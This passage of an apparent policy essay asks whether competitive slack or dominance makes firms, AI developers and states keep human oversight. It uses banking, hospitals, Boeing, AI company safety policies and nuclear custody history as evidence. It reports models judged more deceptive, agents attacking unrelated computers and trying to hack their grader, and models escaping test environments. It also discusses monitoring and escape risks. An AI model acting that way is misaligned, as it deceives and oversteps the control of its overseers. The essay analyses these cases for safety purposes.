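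Furlong and Kwan repeated the test for 1986 to 2003 in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005). Charter value strongly restrained risk-taking in the earlier years but less in the later ones, even though average charter values had risen a lot. By then, banks had more capital to absorb losses, and regulators and investors were paying closer attention to risk. Charter value may have mattered less because these other constraints already limited risk-taking.

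*Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò) found that American banks with more valuable franchises, another name for charters, had less capital and were more likely to become insolvent between 1995 and 2023, the opposite of Keeley's result. Part of a franchise's value came from government guarantees. A bank that expects a rescue does not have to be careful to protect the future profits that make its charter valuable. The European Central Bank (2025) still thinks that a valuable deposit business may discourage risk-taking because banks want to protect it.

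Keeley's account also faces a theoretical objection. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, call the evidence on competition and bank risk mixed and argue that concentration can make banks riskier, because higher interest rates lead borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a business can choose a project that returns 10% for certain, or one that returns 12% three times out of four and otherwise leaves it bankrupt. If it borrows at 3%, it keeps 7% from the safe project and an average of 6.75% from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. If a bank with little competition charges 6%, the business keeps 4% from the safe project and an average of 4.5% from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

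Martinez-Miera and Repullo reply that lower interest rates also reduce what banks earn from borrowers who repay, and that this income helps banks survive defaults. When they include both effects, the risk of bank failure usually falls at first and then rises as competition increases. The safest banking market would then be somewhere between monopoly and full competition. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* points out that a bank with riskier loans isn't necessarily a riskier bank, since it can hold more capital to protect its position.

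Keeley's mechanism would make an AI developer careful only about disasters that could end its own business, and not even about those if it expected the government to rescue it. Boyd and de Nicoló's argument could apply to firms that use AI. An insurer that pays a monopoly price for its AI has less money left to pay people to check the AI's decisions.

### Hospitals and reactors that improved under competition

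In 2006, the British government gave patients in England more choice over which hospital treated them. Hospitals received a fixed price for each type of treatment, so they had to compete on quality. In 2013, Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared how hospitals changed in areas where patients had many alternatives and areas where they had few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and went home sooner, and the hospitals did not spend more.

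In 2015, Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen found that an additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and increased survival among heart-attack patients. The number of hospitals in an area might depend on things that also affect patients' health, so the researchers used differences in hospital numbers that came from politics. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies they might narrowly lose, so those areas tend to have more hospitals than they otherwise would.

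Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. Researchers can use these patients' survival as a sign of the hospital's general quality, but the link to patient choice is indirect.

Competition had much worse results in the same health service in the 1990s, when hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services. In 2008, Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals facing more competition reduced their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. What hospitals competed on mattered more than how many competitors they had, because buyers could see waiting times but nobody published each hospital's death rate.

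Evidence from American nuclear power also gives little support to the idea that protecting firms from competition makes them safer. Utilities with regulated prices sold around half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In 2014, Catherine Hausman found that safety had improved after the sales, even though the reactors were producing more electricity. However, nuclear plant owners have some financial incentive to maintain safety, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Federal inspectors also supervised the plants both before and after the sales.

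Human oversight of AI lacks this advantage when review slows the work down. Customers quickly notice the delay but can't easily see how carefully anyone has checked the result, which makes oversight more like hospital quality in the 1990s.

### Boeing's market of two

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. This happened even though Boeing and Airbus sell nearly all of the world's large passenger jets, a market in which one might expect each firm to have plenty of slack.

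Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in late 2010, and American Airlines ordered large numbers of Airbus aircraft the following summer. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time.

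The pilots' ability to correct the software was a form of human oversight, and Boeing had weakened it to save its customers money. The company left the software out of the pilots' manual and tried to avoid a requirement for simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

A US House committee that investigated the crashes blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, among other causes. It also criticised Boeing for hiding information and the FAA for relying too heavily on Boeing's employees to certify the aircraft.

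Boeing had slack but gave much of it to shareholders, spending more than $40 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Its managers also felt threatened by Airbus, their one rival. The case fits Polborn's prediction that a race between two competitors can be especially dangerous, though a single company can't confirm it. Without Airbus, Boeing might not have hurried, but airlines would have had nobody else to buy from after the crashes. Even with Airbus in the market, many airlines kept their Boeing orders, partly because Airbus already had years of orders to fill.

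This is probably the closest parallel to human oversight of AI among the cases here. A company automated part of a job, treated the people who could override the automation as a cost, and told them too little to override it well. Both deadly failures were public within hours, but if nobody reviews an AI agent's bad decision, it may go unnoticed for months.

### Where the slack goes

Few studies follow a protected firm's extra money directly, but some have examined what managers do when they face less pressure. In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. The laws applied to companies registered in a state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare protected and unprotected factories in the same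 place.

Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and their firms' productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers prefer a quiet life to expanding their firms, much as Hicks had suggested.

If AI developers behaved the same way, they might keep their existing reviewers but avoid the trouble of creating new teams for new kinds of AI. Because AI changes fast, the old oversight could continue long after it had stopped covering most of what the systems do.

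The laws protected these managers from takeovers, not from competitors. In 2010, Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that the laws harmed performance only in industries with weak competition. In other industries, competitors seem to have kept managers alert even when no buyer could replace them. The legal scholar Mark Roe had argued in 2001 that monopoly profits give managers more to waste before the company is in danger, and give managers, employees and shareholders something to fight over.

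Other researchers have questioned the evidence from the takeover laws. In 2018, Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry showed that accounting for other state laws, court rulings and companies' existing defences substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws that protected them. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that protected managers want a quiet life.

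Todd Gormley and David Matsa found in 2016 that managers protected by these laws also tended to avoid risk. They bought businesses that made their companies less likely to get into financial trouble, even when this reduced the companies' value to shareholders. This is the closest the research comes to showing managers using slack to be more cautious, but they were protecting their companies and their own jobs, not people outside them.

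### What the more careful firms had in common

| Industry | Who suffers from carelessness | What outsiders can see | Which firms took more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions testing | The public | Very little | Those with fewer rivals nearby |
| Credit ratings | Investors | Defaults, often years later | Possibly those with less competition from Fitch |
| Smaller airlines | Passengers and the airline | Accidents | The more profitable |
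| American banks to the mid-1980s | Owners and the deposit insurer | Failures, often late | Those with more valuable charters |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Those with more rivals |
| American nuclear reactors | The owner and, in a disaster, the public | Shutdowns and inspection results | Those sold to companies charging market prices |

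Protected firms took more care either because it cost them little, as with the isolated garages, or because a failure would have cost them future profits, as with Keeley's banks. Boeing's case shows that spare money alone was not enough to make a firm more careful.

A firm also has more reason to be careful if someone can see what it does. Rating agencies could inflate their ratings with little immediate risk because proof that a rating was bad might take years to arrive. Hospitals in the 1990s improved what buyers could see and let the rest get worse.

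English hospitals couldn't compete on price because their prices were fixed. Patients wanted good care, so competition improved it. New York also fixed the price of an emissions test, but drivers wanted to pass, so competition made the tests worse. Preventing firms from undercutting one another therefore protects human oversight only if customers want it. If they mainly want fast answers, firms that charge the same price will compete by reviewing less.

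On these tests, human oversight of AI looks more like emissions testing than hospital care. People who aren't customers bear part of the harm, few outsiders can see whether anyone reviews an AI's work, and many customers would rather not wait for a review. A developer with no rivals would lose fewer customers by insisting on review, just as an isolated garage could fail a car without losing the car owner's business. But the garage charged the same fee for a strict test as for a lenient one, while the developer would have to pay its reviewers out of its profit.

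## What AI companies did when ahead and when pressed

AI companies have made similar choices, some with a comfortable lead and some with a rival close behind. Their conduct is better evidence about AI than that of garages or airlines, but there are only a few cases, and most concern when to release a model rather than how closely people supervise it.

### A few companies, a few months apart

Very few companies build the most capable AI. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Four firms of equal size would give a Herfindahl index of 2,500, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in American merger guidelines.

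The leaders are close, though. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can now run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different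 index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

Both measures cover only public models, and a developer may have had a better one in private for months. Even so, Amodei writes that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The industry is concentrated, but rivals threaten all of its leaders, so nobody has yet seen how a secure, dominant AI developer behaves.

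### Google before and after ChatGPT

The closest example is Google, which dominated a neighbouring market, web search. It handled about nine in ten searches worldwide when it announced LaMDA, an AI system for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. Google used the technology internally but didn't release it as a product. From August 2022, it let some members of the public try a few restricted demonstrations. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left to start their own company after failing to persuade Google to release a chatbot.

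OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported on a staff meeting at which employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because people rely on it for correct answers, so a chatbot that made things up would do more damage to its reputation.

This caution did not last. In January 2023, the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its reviews of new AI products. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain six weeks later. According to Bloomberg, the manager in charge of AI governance overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that a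 group of senior executives had made the decision.

The sequence fits the case for dominance very well. Google kept a product back while it had no serious rival, then relaxed its standards within weeks of a competitor's arrival. But Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. This is Arrow's replacement effect. Releasing LaMDA in 2021 would have put Google's search profits at risk, whereas by 2023 ChatGPT threatened those profits whatever Google did.

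Google's worry about its reputation was also sincere, or at least sensible. After Bard made a factual mistake in its first advertisement, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

### How OpenAI's rules treat careless rivals

OpenAI then had the lead, and its testing seems to have become shorter as that lead shrank. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but sometimes only days to examine newer models. OpenAI attributed the shorter tests partly to automation. That may well be true, and automated tests can be better than manual ones, but a few days leave people much less time to notice problems the tests weren't designed to find.

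In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

A clause in the revised policy says OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI later wrote a separate policy to comply with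 European law, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the company will continue to use the Preparedness Framework.

The clause is narrower than a promise to match whatever rivals do. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold while it is losing customers to the careless rival. OpenAI's promise to announce any change at least lets outsiders see when it has used the clause.

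### What Anthropic promises to do with a lead

Anthropic used to make a stricter promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

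On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company now publishes one list of protections it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors. The last row of the table shows the situation that the promises do not cover.

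| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that its catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
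| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and can't make a strong argument for safety | No specific commitment, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

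The policy in the first row almost matches the argument for dominance. Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety, but only while it has one. With rivals only a few months behind, it would rarely have clear evidence that none of them was about to catch up. The company promises least in the situation in the last row, where competitive pressure is greatest.

Anthropic's argument for the change resembles Polborn's model, in which the danger depends only on the most reckless developer. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

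This argument is weaker for the dangers that human oversight is meant to prevent, such as a model escaping its developer's control. If one model already helps criminals make a biological weapon, a second model that also helps them adds relatively little danger. But every additional model adds its own risk of escape, and a developer that holds its model back removes that risk.

Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company gave up its promise because it expected pressure from careless rivals, as Schumpeter's account of competition would predict.

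### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic has nevertheless held models back several times in 2026. In April, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had a lead in this area. A June review by Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them.

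On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The company could have been waiting for these safeguards, since two months is a plausible time to build and test them. Other motives would have led to the same decision. A powerful model is expensive to run, so a developer short of computing power might want only a few customers at first. The company might also have wanted to avoid lawsuits over a damaging attack, or to gain publicity from having a model too powerful to sell. We can't tell from the delay alone which motive mattered most.

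OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by a competitive lead, because the company had no lead to spare. It had planned to release the model in October, but on 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

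Competition at the time was intense. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on the industry, 佘 (2026) observes that the American companies made a show of calling for a slowdown while releasing one flagship model after another. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October.

But the delay may not have hurt OpenAI much. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI also had a recent reason to worry about its reputation. Amodei describes a swarm of its agents attacking computers unrelated to their task, then trying to hack into the system that was grading them. Customers who let an agent use their email and bank accounts don't want one that exceeds its instructions, so in this case the safer model was probably also the better product.

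Anthropic gave up more in its latest delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay was not a response to a specific incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing and running models to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

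Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model at the time, but its lead was short. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will lose less than six weeks, because it is continuing its smaller experiments and expects to recover some of the time, though far from all of it.

Anthropic had also raised $81 billion from its first public share sale less than two weeks earlier, and its founders have enough votes to overrule impatient shareholders. It therefore had unusual freedom from financial pressure for a firm with such close rivals. Some of the work protects Anthropic's own interests, since a thief who copied the weights could give a competitor the model that Anthropic had paid to train.

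Amodei also hopes to influence competitors. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, interprets the delay as an attempt to nudge other companies towards a larger slowdown. Amodei describes influencing competitors through hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

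If that is right, competition for employees can reward caution even while competition for customers punishes it. Amodei points out that it also gives a leading company more influence, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that wants to set an example by leading has to improve its models quickly enough to stay ahead.

### Careful releases with less human review

Google decided which products to sell, and Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview. These decisions did not require anyone to check more of what an AI system does once it is working. A developer can keep a model from the public for a year while using it internally with hardly any supervision, and Forethought's worry about a single AI project is partly that it could do this.

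Anthropic also delayed "full internal deployment" of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls, according to a statement by Amodei that Johnson quotes. This is closer to human oversight, because it limited what the AI could do until people had better ways to monitor it.

However, much of that monitoring will be automated. In its scaling policy, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state for its most advanced AI development. It will keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. People will presumably read only a small part of what the AI flags, as they do now.

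Anthropic became more careful about training and releasing models while making the automated check the default for many Claude Code users. Competitive slack doesn't explain this combination very well, because Anthropic thought the automated check was safer as well as faster. A dominant company with the same beliefs would probably make the same choice.

Anthropic has let more people check its work. It shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, and it will have at least one outside expert review the reports on its most capable models and comment publicly. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have access similar to an employee's. These people can find out whether the monitoring works, though they can't approve each step an agent takes.

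Anthropic thinks that developers of AI able to automate research will probably need controls to stop any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing the rules for using it. Such controls would make it much harder to seize power secretly. Anthropic plans to have AI look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, but it lists the control on chief executives among the recommendations it doesn't promise to follow unilaterally.

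### The gap between acting alone and acting together

The difference between what a company does alone and what it wants everyone to do is a rough measure of competitive pressure. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, so that people could study the model first. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period of only 14 days.

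The proposed law would therefore make Anthropic wait four to six times as long as it is willing to wait on its own. Competition is the obvious reason, but it may not be the only one. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, and a company might reasonably start with a short trial. He might also be asking Congress for more than he expects it to pass.

Amodei's September plan follows a similar pattern. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, who hardly slow a company down, but left limits on the pace of progress to agreements between companies and governments.

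This comparison has an advantage over the other cases because it concerns one company with one set of beliefs at one time. But it suggests only that Anthropic would be more cautious if competitors couldn't overtake it. A rule that applied to every company would have that effect, and a monopoly might too, if the monopolist still wanted the longer wait when it had no competitors to be compared with.

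### Why nobody can say how much a lead matters

There seems to be no systematic study of whether AI developers become more cautious when their lead grows. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closest, but its participants played for small sums and had no AI model to release.

A study of real developers would need three measurements for each major model: the developer's lead when training finished, how long the developer then waited before release, and how much of the model's work people reviewed. Raschka's method gives a reasonable estimate of the lead, at least for public models. Companies sometimes disclose how long they waited, but rarely how much of the model's work people reviewed.

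Even with those figures, cause and effect would be hard to separate. A developer that delays for safety reasons gives its rivals time to catch up, so careful companies might have short leads because they were careful. A researcher who only compared leads with delays could then conclude that a lead makes no difference.

The public record is also biased, because companies announce delays that make them look responsible but have no reason to announce that they rushed a model out. We know about Bard's internal reviews because employees spoke to reporters. The delays of autumn 2026 also came after a summer in which several developers' models escaped from their test environments. Those escapes could have frightened all the companies into being more careful, even though competition was as close as ever.

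Google's reversal and Anthropic's change of policy are therefore reasonable evidence that companies consider competitors when deciding how cautious to be. Neither case shows how much more cautious a company would be with a longer lead, and neither shows a company using its lead to have people review more of its AI's decisions.

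## Whether a dominant state escapes the pressure

If the American AI developers merged, the new company would have no rival at home, but China would still be developing AI. The US government might press the company to hurry for the sake of national security. Whether people had more time to supervise its AI would depend on how far ahead of China it was and how China responded to the merger.

### What a longer lead would buy

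Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up American AI could reduce racing, because the further ahead the United States is, the more slowly it can develop AI later, when the systems become dangerous. Merging American AI projects would pool their computing power and might lengthen the lead.

Suppose the United States is 24 months from an AI that it would want to study before going any further, and China is 30 months away. The Americans could then pause for six months without falling behind. If they merged their AI projects and cut their time to 18 months, they could pause for a year. But if China merged its own projects in response and cut its time to 22 months, the Americans could pause for only four months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner.

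The merger might also slow the Americans down. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to hinder it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. The project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, but China would have more reason to try, and a successful theft could eliminate most of the American lead at once.

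Even a long lead helps only if the government is willing to use it to pause. A government that had merged the projects to beat China would find pausing politically harder. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to intensify the race with China, although they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to speed up.

### The case for racing

The best-known case for a national race comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. He argued that it could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

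Racing might also help safety research, because researchers may learn most from the most capable models and those models could do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) acknowledge this in *Against racing to AGI*, but reply that racing leaves less time to study each model before a better one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of finding out when a system is too dangerous to use, which achieves little if a government isn't willing to stop.

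Experts on international security disagree about whether speed is dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten this period. Miles Brundage answers that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the racers being open with each other, but a state trying to win has good reasons for secrecy.

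Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's assumption about military advantage and argue that it makes racing a bad idea. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in what AI can do. A sudden leap would leave people very little time to learn how to control the system. Aschenbrenner hopes to use a lead for safety work, but such a leap might make that hard.

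A rival that thought it was losing might also attack American data centres. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't see the project, or thought it still had a good chance of winning. But if China did have a good chance of winning, the American lead would be too short to leave time for safety.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could give anyone such an advantage. Nuclear powers could protect their weapons with decoys and other countermeasures, and an attacker couldn't test a disarming strike in advance. If Fearon is right, losing the race would be less of a disaster, so states would have less reason to join it. The winner also couldn't become secure the way a monopolist can, because its rivals would still have nuclear weapons.

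### How much trust restraint requires

The disagreement is partly about what each state gains if it races and the other doesn't. The table gives one state's payoff under three sets of assumptions. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

| Whose assumptions | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
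| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after weighing the risks and benefits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the supporters' assumptions, states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above about 11%, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

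The middle row gives a state less reason to hold back than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. Racing is no worse than holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their argument for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that cooperation brings extra benefits and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Even if the extra benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be the better choice only if the state were more than 50% confident that its rival would do the same.

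It isn't clear that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and cite research that traces the idea of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations in the United States. American policy is inconsistent. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but his administration has also let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. Either country could still start a race by wrongly believing that the other had already begun.

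### Nuclear weapons under the American monopoly

Nuclear weapons offer a historical comparison. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. If dominance helps a state keep burdensome controls, American controls should have been stronger before that date than after it. They were, but they had begun to weaken before the Soviet test.

The US Army held the first atomic bombs. Congress then created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it custody of the weapons, and it took over at the end of 1946. The armed forces wanted them back. According to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), officers argued that they needed immediate access in an emergency and couldn't rely on weapons they had never handled. The commission's scientists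 thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. In April 1947 there were only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled.

On 21 July 1948, four weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer custody of atomic weapons to the military. Truman refused, and announced on 24 July that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities".

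This fits the case for dominance, since Truman could accept some delay while no other country had a bomb. But he also mentioned the close connection between custody and weapons research, and he told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections, which suggests that domestic politics played a part.

Civilian control had weakened in practice before the Soviet test. From June 1949, military personnel did most of the inspection and maintenance at the storage sites, under the commission's supervision, because the commission didn't have enough staff. At one site, 11 commission employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel. No other country had nuclear weapons yet, so rivalry with another nuclear power can't explain this change.

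### What changed after the Soviet test

Custody then passed to the military in stages over ten years.

| Date | Change | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Truman sends bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier | The Korean War and a shortage of transport aircraft |
| April 1951 | Truman gives the military a small number of nuclear cores, which go to Guam in June | Readiness for a wider war |
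| June 1953 | President Eisenhower allows cores on ships and at bases where the US needs no other country's consent | Faster use in an emergency |
| April 1956 | Eisenhower approves automatic transfer of the commission's remaining finished weapons in an emergency | Delays in a practice alert in 1955 |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military custody of the most powerful weapons at its bases and on its ships | Military officers had already been holding these weapons for the commission since 1957, so its custody was largely a formality |

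Rivalry drove most of these steps, because readiness mattered more once the Soviet Union could strike back. But technology also made civilian custody harder. In early bombs the nuclear core was a separate capsule, so civilians could keep it while the military held the rest. Later designs had the nuclear material built in, which removed this safeguard. The stockpile also grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, and the military kept them at many more sites.

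The military had asked for custody well before the Soviet test, for some of the same reasons, but the test made refusing more dangerous.

### Permission given in advance

Having custody of a weapon doesn't give an officer permission to use it. A National Security Council policy paper, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (1956), left the president to decide whether to give that permission in advance. Later that year, Eisenhower gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against air attack, and on 22 May 1957 he approved guidelines for wider permission. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) established from declassified documents that the detailed instructions followed in late 1959.

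Eisenhower's instructions let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that the instructions covered nuclear attacks on the United States and major attacks, nuclear or not, on its forces abroad. If Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

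This pressure came from rivalry and technology together. Soviet weapons created the threat of a sudden nuclear attack, and fast bombers and missiles reduced the time a president would have to decide how to respond. AI could shorten that time again, so even a small gap between rivals may matter a great deal.

Eisenhower nevertheless kept trying to limit the permission he was giving. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority by accident, and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read it. The permission lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

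Other controls became stricter while the rivalry was intense. Until March 1960, several senior commanders could each declare an emergency that automatically transferred the commission's remaining weapons to the military. After that, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority could order the transfer. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent anyone without the right code from using the weapon. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union.

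A lock barely delays a weapon's use if the code arrives promptly, and it prevents accidents and thefts that would endanger the weapon's owner. Civilian custodians, however, slowed the movement of the most powerful weapons, which they had to accompany in transit until 1956. Rivalry seems to have put the most pressure on controls that caused delay. For AI, this suggests that states in a close race might keep shutdown switches and access codes but give up human approval of each action.

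The end of the Cold War provides some evidence in the other direction. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off constant alert, which gave people more time to think. But many land-based missiles stayed on alert because Russia still had the weapons to destroy them.

Throughout this history, the United States moved authority from some people to others but never gave a machine the decision to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system came closer to automation. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and warn that states losing ground to stronger rivals may find such systems attractive.

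### Human control of military AI

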